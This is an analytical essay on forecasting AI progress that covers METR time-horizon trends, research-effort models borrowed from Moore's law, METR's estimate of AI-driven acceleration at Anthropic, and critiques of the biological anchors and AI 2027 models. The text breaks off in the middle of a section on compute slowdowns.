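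Naam's comparison with company data from November 2026 challenges the rate of progress as well as the level. The gaps of 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google compare similar models at an 80% success rate. He also estimated the horizon of the best model available on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). These ratios are larger partly because they compare different models.

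Naam's benchmark horizons are figures that other people extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR did not measure them. If the conversion from that index to hours is wrong, all the ratios are wrong too. METR would also expect a large gap. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and it has found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

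Critics also told Naam that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which could greatly shorten a model's 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% of real requests can't be completed by anyone and that Ord's constant failure rate holds for the rest. The model then has to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon is 3.7 times shorter than if every task were possible. If 20% are impossible, the horizon is zero, however good the model is. Kwa makes the same point about METR's own tests, where a few broken tasks would give every model a 99% horizon of zero.

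However, impossible tasks can't explain slow growth if their share stays the same, because the shortened horizon would still double as often as before. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's line imply. Four months of data from one company can't establish a different trend, and employees may have started giving the models harder work during that time. But if the difference continues for another year, METR's line could stay straight while becoming a poor guide to how quickly AI takes over real research.

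## Researcher effort behind Moore's law and AI algorithms

Chip density followed Moore's law for decades, but only while the industry kept adding researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. AI research may depend on growing effort in the same way, but its inputs have grown much faster and now include AI itself.

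### Counting researchers by what they cost

Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of chip companies and their equipment suppliers and divided it by the wage of highly skilled workers. Spending $200 million in a year when such workers earn $100,000 counts as 2,000 effective researchers, even if much of the money goes to equipment. Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by this effort. Chip density grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014 while effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7% a year.

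They also found declining research productivity in agriculture and medicine. Across the American economy, research effort had to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate. Nintil notes that a later study by Boeing and Hünermund, using the same method, found similar declines outside the United States.

Not everyone thinks this shows that ideas are getting harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. By its count, chips had gone through 25 doublings and were 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. It argues that going from 32 million to 64 million is a far bigger step than going from one to two, so we shouldn't expect it to take the same number of people. Measured by the density each researcher adds, productivity has risen more than a millionfold. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but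 it doesn't help someone who wants to extend Moore's law, because the trend is a constant percentage growth rate and the industry used more and more people to maintain it.

The chip industry may not have needed 18 times as many researchers to sustain Moore's law. Chip companies could afford more research as their sales grew, and rivals often worked on the same problems separately. Some of the effort also went into clock speed, power use and multi-core designs, which don't raise transistor density. Perhaps ten times as many researchers would have been enough, but nobody held the number constant to test whether the increase was necessary.

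### What happens when effort stops growing

Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, had proposed an equation for this kind of progress in the 1990s. In one common form it is:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the level of the technology, such as transistors per chip, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising.
- E is research effort.
- λ is how much extra effort speeds things up. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work.
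- β is how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. If β is 0, constant effort produces constant exponential growth.
- k is a constant.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth of A = k × E^λ / A^β

For this to stay constant, E^λ and A^β have to rise at the same rate, which means that λ × growth of E = β × growth of A. So:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, or 6.7% a year, while chip density grew by 35% a year. λ/β was therefore about 5, meaning that each 1% of extra effort went with about 5% more density. In this model, effort must still rise forever to keep the trend line perfectly straight.

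Now suppose the industry freezes its research effort. With E fixed, A^β rises by the same amount every year, and at the moment of the freeze that amount is λ × the former growth rate of E, as a fraction of A^β. After t years, the growth rate of A is therefore:

old growth rate / (1 + λ × former growth of E × t)

β has dropped out. The speed of the slowdown depends only on λ and on how fast effort had been growing before. The table sets λ to 1 and compares chips with an imaginary technology whose research effort had doubled every year.

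| Years after the freeze | Pace if effort had grown 6.7% a year | Pace if effort had doubled every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% of the old pace | 59% |
| 3 | 83% | 32% |
| 5 | 75% | 22% |
| 15 | 50% | 9% |

Chip progress would have slowed gradually. Five years after a freeze, chips would have been 4.5 times as dense, compared with 5.7 times on the old trend line, and a forecaster could easily have mistaken the gap for noise. After 15 years, they would have been 36 times as dense, compared with 181 times. The other technology would lose two thirds of its pace in three years. Both trend lines could have been equally straight until the freeze, so a good fit doesn't show which column a trend belongs in.

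### How fast AI methods improve

In AI, the closest equivalent to chip density is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that give the same performance for less computing power. In an early estimate from 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that training a program to recognise images as well as the leading system of 2012 took 44 times less computing power by 2019, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, or 2.8 times a year, with a plausible range from 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about four times a year.

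These numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten, and that much of the measured algorithmic progress may come from better training data. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the total by adding up the gains from individual improvements. The accepted estimate was a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but in small models they could account for less than a 100-fold gain, or about 1.5 times a year. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers grows with the size of the training run, so a laboratory that stopped building bigger models would also lose part of this algorithmic progress.

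The best current estimates are probably the laboratories' own, which they rarely publish.

### Growth in people and computing power

Research effort at an AI laboratory combines researchers' work, such as thinking of ideas and writing code, with computing power for experiments. Kwa (2026) puts the growth in compute at threefold a year. According to Epoch AI, the top laboratories have expanded faster than the world's total supply of AI compute because their revenue and funding have grown so quickly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualized 8 times early in 2026.

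Data on staff numbers are much less complete. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in late 2023 and more than 1,700 by September 2024, but those figures include non-research staff, such as salespeople. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how much research AI performs, how well they oversee its actions and how they divide their compute, but not how many human researchers they have.

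This allows a rough estimate of λ/β, with some guesswork. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which research output is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute triples and the number of researchers doubles each year, research effort grows by a factor of 2^0.55 × 3^0.45, or 2.4, a year. Ho's estimate that methods improve by a factor of 2.8 a year then gives λ/β of about 1.2, and his range gives 0.7 to 1.9. This is only a sanity check, because the inputs and outputs come from different years.

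More careful estimates give similar results. Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated a ratio a little below 1 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good development records. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, used a median of 1.2 for AI software in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. All of these are well below the 5 for chips. AI methods have improved quickly mainly because the effort behind them has grown fast, which puts AI nearer to the right-hand column of the table.

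### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until recently, nearly everything known about AI's contribution to this effort came from the AI companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, was the first detailed look by outsiders. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

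METR concluded that Anthropic has probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is that scores on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

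For models from all developers, the speed-up is only 1.4 times. METR's time-horizon line is consistent with that, since horizons now double 1.7 times as fast as Greenblatt estimated for 2024 and 1.2 times as fast as he estimated for 2025. Either Anthropic's models have improved faster than its competitors', or something about Anthropic's scores exaggerates the change. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

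*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the current acceleration wasn't caused by faster growth in training compute. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic attributed the gains of Claude Mythos Preview, its big step forward in April 2026, to human research, and kept the details private. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

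Outsiders can't check most of this. METR states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. This makes it hard to apply the rule that a trend needs a known mechanism. There may well be a mechanism, and a competent group has looked at it, but everyone else has to rely on that group's judgment.

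### From double the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two. The calculation by Cotra that the opening section used as an example of a formula without a theory has four steps, each with its own assumption:

1. **AI caused a doubling.** She starts from METR's central estimate and assumes that AI was responsible for most of it.
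2. **Training compute kept growing at its old rate.** Better methods then have to supply all of the speed-up, by improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
3. **Labour and experiments matter equally, and compute for experiments didn't speed up.** This is why she squares the 2 to 3, which gives 4 to 9 times the labour.
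4. **Ideas are getting harder to find.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, labour has to be higher still, and she settles on about 10 times.

She uses "10 times" to mean that it is as if each researcher lived through ten working days for every day that passed outside, not that there are ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

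The figure of 2.5 to 3 in step 2 comes from a guess about how much of past progress was due to training compute. If c is the growth rate of training compute, a is the old growth rate of methods, and AI multiplies the total by s, methods must speed up by:

s + (s − 1) × c/a

With s = 2, this gives 3 if the two contributed equally and 2.5 if methods contributed twice as much. But if Gundlach's slower figures are right, c/a might be 2 or more. Methods would then have to speed up at least fourfold, and labour would have to increase at least 16-fold. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress therefore makes Cotra's answer uncertain, and the squaring in step 3 increases that uncertainty.

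Uncertainty about the overall speed-up has the same effect. The table uses c/a between 0.5 and 1, and stops before step 4.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in methods | Speed-up in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
| 2 | 2.5–3 | 6.3–9 |
| 3 | 4–5 | 16–25 |

METR's informal range for the overall speed-up, 1.3 to 3, therefore covers anything from about 2 to 25 times the labour.

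Jones's equation can be used to estimate the size of step 4. Suppose λ is 1, and sustaining the old pace took 60% more research effort each year. After half a year with methods improving 2.5 times as fast, maintaining the new pace takes about 1.4 times as much effort as it otherwise would. If the extra effort can come only from labour, labour must double again, from about 6 times to 12 or 13. So Cotra's 10 is reasonable given her other assumptions, and might be too low.

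### Other ways to measure the speed-up

Cotra notes that her figure is close to Anthropic staff's own estimate for themselves of about 12 times. Surveys that ask people how much faster they have become have a poor record, though. In METR's 2025 experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) criticized the sample size and framing of a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, and concluded that the results were little evidence about overall risk. When Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in output earlier in 2026, Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a true fourfold speed-up of all their work was very unlikely.

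Kwa estimates how much AI speeds up research from code output instead of self-reports. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the standard formula gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or 2.8. This figure barely changes whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other research work. He then adjusts for AI speeding up routine code more than important code, writing wordier code and producing code that nobody needed, which lowers his estimate to around 2.5. This is his own opinion, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

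Running Cotra's steps 2 and 3 backwards from 2.5 gives an overall speed-up of only 1.3 to 1.4 times, which would fit the figure for all developers but not a doubling at Anthropic. Kwa was writing in July about older models and left out help with tasks other than code, so both estimates could have been right when they were made. But for that to be true, labour would have had to speed up another fourfold in a few months.

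A randomized experiment would be better than either approach, and METR has now piloted one. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. For Fable 5 to make people ten times as fast as they would be without AI, Opus 4.6 would already have to make them about 5.5 times as fast. The pilot tested only one task, so it can't settle the argument, but a larger version could.

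### Separating labour from compute

Step 3 has a weak point because METR's public findings rule out faster growth in compute for *training*, but not in the compute laboratories use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly had many more ideas ready to test would buy or divert more compute to test them.

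Suppose AI speeds up labour K-fold and the company also raises its compute for experiments K-fold. Under Greenblatt's formula, research output rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. Making methods improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast would then take 2.5 to 3 times the labour, with no squaring. That is close to Kwa's estimate. On this view, labour accounts for 55% of what METR attributed to AI, and AI's share of the acceleration drops from 80% to 44%.

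Tadepalli is probably right that some of this happened, but a full K-fold increase is a lot on top of growth that was already threefold a year. Anthropic would have had to find more chips or take them from training and paying customers. Part of the disagreement is also about how to assign credit. If the extra chips were useful only because AI could write the code for the extra experiments, METR could reasonably count the chips' contribution as AI's.

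Past data are unlikely to separate the two inputs. They have risen together, as time and cumulative production did in the technology cost data, and any formula that tries to give each its own effect will have the same trouble as Nordhaus's. The form of the formula is uncertain as well. Greenblatt's and Cotra's both assume that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. Suppose instead that research output is the harmonic mean of the two, so that each soon holds back the other:

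output = 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute)

If labour becomes infinitely fast and compute stays the same, output only doubles, so methods could not have improved 2.5 times as fast without more compute for experiments. If METR is right about the doubling and its cause, then either labour can replace compute fairly easily or Anthropic added much more compute. The laboratories know which is true because they can see how much compute each experiment used.

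### Bending either way

When AI is counted as a researcher, Jones's equation can imply that a trend line will either steepen or flatten. People who ask for a mechanism usually expect it to show where the line will flatten.

Feedback could bend the trend upward. If better AI does more of the research, E rises along with A. In the simplest version, E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ/β is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and growth accelerates without limit. If it is below 1, growth slows as A rises. Estimates of λ/β for AI software fall on both sides of 1.

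The condition is stricter because research also needs compute for experiments. If that compute stays fixed and labour has a weight of 0.55, λ/β has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. But better AI may do more than add labour in proportion, since it can have better ideas as well as more of them. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. By "naive" she means that it assumes nothing slows the acceleration. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the coming year.

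The same equation applies to a slowdown. Suppose AI has made researchers ten times as fast and methods improve 2.5 times as fast, and then its help stops increasing. Effort is now higher, but the long-run growth rate of A depends on how fast effort grows, not on its level. If effort goes back to doubling every year, and λ is 1, the pace drops from 2.5 times the old rate to 1.4 times after one year and 1.2 times after two. A forecaster who fitted a line to the fast months would badly overestimate later progress, even though AI was still doing an enormous amount of research.

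So it is useful to track whether AI's help is still increasing. One number that might show this is the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude "leads", which the company put at 26 percent, as Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. This share doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the work, because AI might be doing the easiest quarter of it or the hardest. But if the share keeps rising, that would at least suggest that research effort is still growing.

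Among forecasters who used a mechanism, Greenblatt had one of the most detailed. *My picture of the present in AI* explains why engineers working 1.6 times as fast would speed up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times, since engineering is one part of labour, labour is one input to better methods, and better methods are one source of progress. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is 1.9. Greenblatt got the direction right, but his estimate was much too low, although 1.3 is just inside the range that METR considers possible. Someone who had extended Anthropic's old trend would have predicted no speed-up.

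## AI forecasts built from causal models: biological anchors and AI 2027

Greenblatt forecast one quantity a few months ahead. Other forecasters have built causal models of progress up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can. If trend lines need mechanisms to be trusted, these models should have done well. Two of the best known are old enough to check in part: Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model of 2020, and the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025.

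### How biological anchors worked

Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked when somebody could afford to train an AI with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her model has four main inputs:

1. **Compute required.** This is the number of calculations needed to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. No existing system could show what it was, so Cotra used several guesses from biology. One took the computing power of a human brain and estimated how much training a network of that size would need. Another added up the calculations in all animal brains over the course of evolution. She combined the guesses in a weighted average.
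2. **Algorithmic progress.** Better methods lower the requirement each year.
3. **Hardware price.** A dollar buys more computation each year.
4. **Spending.** Companies pay more for their largest training runs each year.

Multiplying the growth rates of the last three gives the growth of effective compute, and the AI arrives when effective compute reaches the requirement. Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s, but in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

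### Two growth rates that were too low

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, revisits the model using a 2025 comparison by John Crox that draws on Epoch AI data. Cotra expected annual growth of 1.4-fold in spending, 1.3-fold in computation per dollar and 1.3-fold in algorithmic efficiency, or 2.4-fold in total. (Alexander's text gives 3.6-fold, which doesn't match the inputs in his table.) Epoch's figures are 3.6-fold for computing power and 3-fold for algorithmic efficiency, or 10.7-fold in total. Crox put these figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got a forecast of AGI in 2030.

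Alexander concludes that algorithmic progress was "where all the action was". A rough calculation suggests that the error in computing power mattered nearly as much. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 calculations, and Alexander describes the distance to AGI as a factor of a trillion. The table shows how long a trillionfold increase takes at constant growth rates.

| Growth rates | Effective compute per year | Years needed | Date |
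|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4× | 32 | 2052 |
| Cotra's, with Epoch's figure for methods | 5.5× | 16 | 2036 |
| Cotra's, with Epoch's figure for computing power | 4.7× | 18 | 2038 |
| Epoch's | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

The biology drew much of the criticism but had less effect on the forecast date. A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by less than three years at Cotra's growth rates and by one year at Epoch's.

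Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which implies a gain of 1.7 times a year. She lowered it because researchers could optimize directly for that narrow benchmark, but not yet for transformative AI. Without her adjustment, the calculation above gives 2045, which is still late. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured pace varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and the image benchmark was an easy one. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that this was the wrong place to save time.

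The model's causal structure was mostly sound, but it multiplied trend lines together, and those lines were too shallow. Cotra also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, blamed this overconfidence on her use of single values, rather than ranges, for inputs such as algorithmic progress. The 2030 date agrees with what many forecasters now expect, but that doesn't show it is right. Nobody has built AGI, so only the model's inputs can be checked against real data so far.

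Some older forecasts based on simpler comparisons with the brain now look better than Cotra's. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given it even odds by 2028. But Hans Moravec used the same approach in 1988 and predicted 2010, which was too early.

### Whether the answer came first

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's forecast in advance. If she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else, without intending to deceive anyone, until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed it largely to thinking and conversation rather than to events.

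Alexander had considered this but come to doubt it, because Cotra had used what he believed was the only suitable study of algorithmic progress, and most of her other inputs were about right, so she had little room to adjust them. The commenter replied that her revision listed about five changes that brought the date forward, and none of them was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the model in 2020 could therefore have given an earlier date.

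That reply shows that Cotra could have adjusted the answer, but not that she did. The commenter admits that the theory is worryingly hard to falsify. Forecasters can protect themselves by choosing their inputs before they see the result. A trend line has fewer inputs to adjust, although forecasters can still choose which years to fit.

### The curve behind AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. That was their most likely year, and their median dates were later. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic made the accompanying forecast of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The simpler version of their model has four steps:

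1. Start from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes that doubles every 4.5 months.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of human work and Lifland chose 10 years.
3. Choose the shape of the curve. They gave about a 40% chance to doublings of constant length, and another 40% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before.
4. Speed everything up to allow for AI's help with research.

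titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to the shrinking doublings. titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, showed that they add up to a finite time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

If each doubling takes less time than the last, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Before step 4, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's threshold in 45 months and Lifland's in 73 if the doubling time is constant, or in 29 and 37 months if it shrinks. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, but reaching it takes only eight more months when the doubling time shrinks. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

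Lifland and Jurkovic's best argument for this curve was that going from one-month to two-month tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal thought this argument was weak, partly because AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't imply that each doubling takes exactly 10% less time, and the original simulations put no uncertainty on that figure.

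titotal also found little validation. Running the model backwards implied that AI progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own guess was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. In the more complicated version that the authors preferred, the write-up fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering. The simulation didn't use that curve, because the forecasters had entered their own dates for when AI would match the best human score.

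Past data couldn't justify the choice of curve. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and both fit almost equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave only a few months. titotal then drew six curves, including the slower of these two, and explained why progress might follow each one. The dates these six gave for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

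The AI Futures Project accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that the project had never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". This is a fair defence of building a model, since writing down the assumptions allowed titotal to find the mistakes. But it doesn't address the complaint that the public took rough guesses for rigorous research.

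### The December 2025 replacement

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original model with one that has three stages: AI automates coding, then acquires "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), and then improves itself without human researchers. With Lifland's median settings, it forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old model forecast January 2027 if doubling times shrank and September 2028 if they stayed constant.

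The forecasters attribute the change in date more to improvements in the model than to new evidence. About two years of the five-year delay from January 2027 came from expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated. The old model left out diminishing returns to research and contained a bug that exaggerated AI's early contribution. Slower growth in computing power and staff added a year, counting the compute needed for experiments added another, and revised estimates of other inputs added the remaining year.

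Even with a causal model, METR's trend line still determined the forecast date for automating coding. The justification for extending the line for a few years was a version of the Lindy rule. The date depended heavily on the shape of the extension. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found that replacing his accelerating curve with a plain exponential delayed the forecast date for full coding automation by five years, to 2034. Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters in the model and found that the one controlling this acceleration could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

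Kwa built an eight-parameter alternative in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It leaves out time horizons and relates the share of research tasks that AI can do to effective compute. His median for 99% automation was late 2032, so most of the larger model's extra detail had made little difference. But his model, like the larger one, couldn't be tested on earlier years, because it is mainly about the effects of automation and there was hardly any before 2025.

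### How AI 2027 has done so far

In the summer of 2025, a plain exponential fit GPT-5's result better than the AI 2027 team's accelerating curve did. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes in February, METR's seven-month doubling time gives 26 minutes. The AI 2027 team's published curve reached four hours by the end of the year, and a reader called GPT-5's result strong evidence against it.

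But that graph didn't come from the model, as titotal had already complained. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that time horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace on the graph but 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast run of the model. Across all their numerical predictions, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to 75%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the 85% they had predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted.

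Later data fit faster growth better. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of about an hour in February 2025 and covers 21 months. AI 2027 used 80% horizons, but 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

| Trend | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR's original line, doubling every 7 months | 8 hours |
| AI 2027, doubling every 4.5 months | 25 hours |
| AI 2027, each doubling 10% shorter | 62 hours |
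| Measured | roughly 40 hours |

Both AI 2027 rows leave out the allowance for AI's help with research, which would raise them. The measured figure is between them, so it doesn't settle which shape is right. The seven-month line, which had looked accurate in August 2025, was too low by a factor of five. Lifland and Jurkovic did better mainly because they started from a faster recent doubling time, which a forecaster could have taken from the trend line without a causal model.

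The AI Futures Project revised its dates as new data came in. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the project added two other forecasting methods, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

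Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, had implied less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. METR's estimate is tentative, so the forecasts may have missed by less than it appears. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all changed their forecasts anyway, and now expect an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

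To get new dates, the model's builders kept only the simulated futures that matched the speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. Since the causal model had failed a test, they also extended several simple trends as a check, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs, and got dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

### When there is no line to extend

Ege Erdil, who worked on the Stockfish estimate, argues that forecasters can measure and extrapolate AI's progress on a task only once AI can partly do it. Until then, they have to reason from first principles about what the task requires.

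In 2020, AI could do almost none of the work that interested Cotra, so she used brains and evolution to estimate how much computation that work would require. By 2025, AI could complete software tasks that took people an hour, and the AI Futures Project judged METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete to be better evidence than the brain. For work that AI still does badly, such as designing useful new evaluations, a forecaster is closer to Cotra's position in 2020. It is hard to decide which kind of task matters, because METR's tasks have a good trend line, but automating all of AI research may depend on abilities that those tasks hardly test.

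A trend line also contains assumptions about spending, staff and AI's help with research, but it combines them into one slope. When progress outpaced METR's original line, nobody could tell from the line which assumption had failed. Cotra's model was less accurate, but Crox could identify two bad inputs and replace them.

Correcting a model's visible assumptions may not improve its forecast. Lifland's team fixed errors in 2025 and moved its forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder from 2027 or 2028 to the end of 2031. If the team's current view is right, the earlier forecast was more accurate, because its errors partly offset an underestimate of how much AI would speed up research. The case for a causal model is stronger when a forecaster knows that one input is about to change, because the forecaster can include that change in even a rough model but not in a trend line.

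## Forecasting AI when compute growth is expected to slow

Compute, the computing power that laboratories use to train models and run experiments, is the AI input that forecasters most often expect to change. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress along METR's trend line. Becker is the METR researcher who defends straight lines, and here he describes when he thinks the line should bend. A year later the line had steepened, and the leading laboratories were still tripling or quadrupling their spending on compute every year.

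### From compute to time horizon

The model has four steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. The model doesn't assume any particular curve linking the two.
2. Better methods come from experiments. The model uses Jones's equation for research, with compute for experiments as the only input. In the long run, methods then improve at λ/β times the growth rate of that compute.
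3. Training and experiments each take a constant share of a laboratory's research compute, so both grow as fast as the total.
4. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates. Given the first three steps, this requires that each 1% of extra effective compute lengthened the horizon by the same percentage, ε, throughout that period.

Together these give:

growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

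If ε and λ/β stay the same, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. These rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so half of fourfold growth a year is twofold growth. A horizon that had been doubling every seven months would eventually double every 14 months. The change would be gradual, because methods would keep benefiting from earlier compute growth. If λ is 1 and compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold a year, half of the adjustment would take about seven months.

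Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The horizon grew 3.3-fold a year on METR's original trend line, which would require effective compute to grow 14-fold a year. They attribute about 3.5-fold of that to better methods, leaving about fourfold for training compute. But their 95% interval for methods runs from twofold to 37-fold a year, so the split is very uncertain.

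### A test on two families of models

Testing the first step requires models that differ in compute but not in methods. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families come close, since each includes several sizes trained in nearly the same way. The researchers converted Qwen's benchmark scores into time horizons and ran Llama on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

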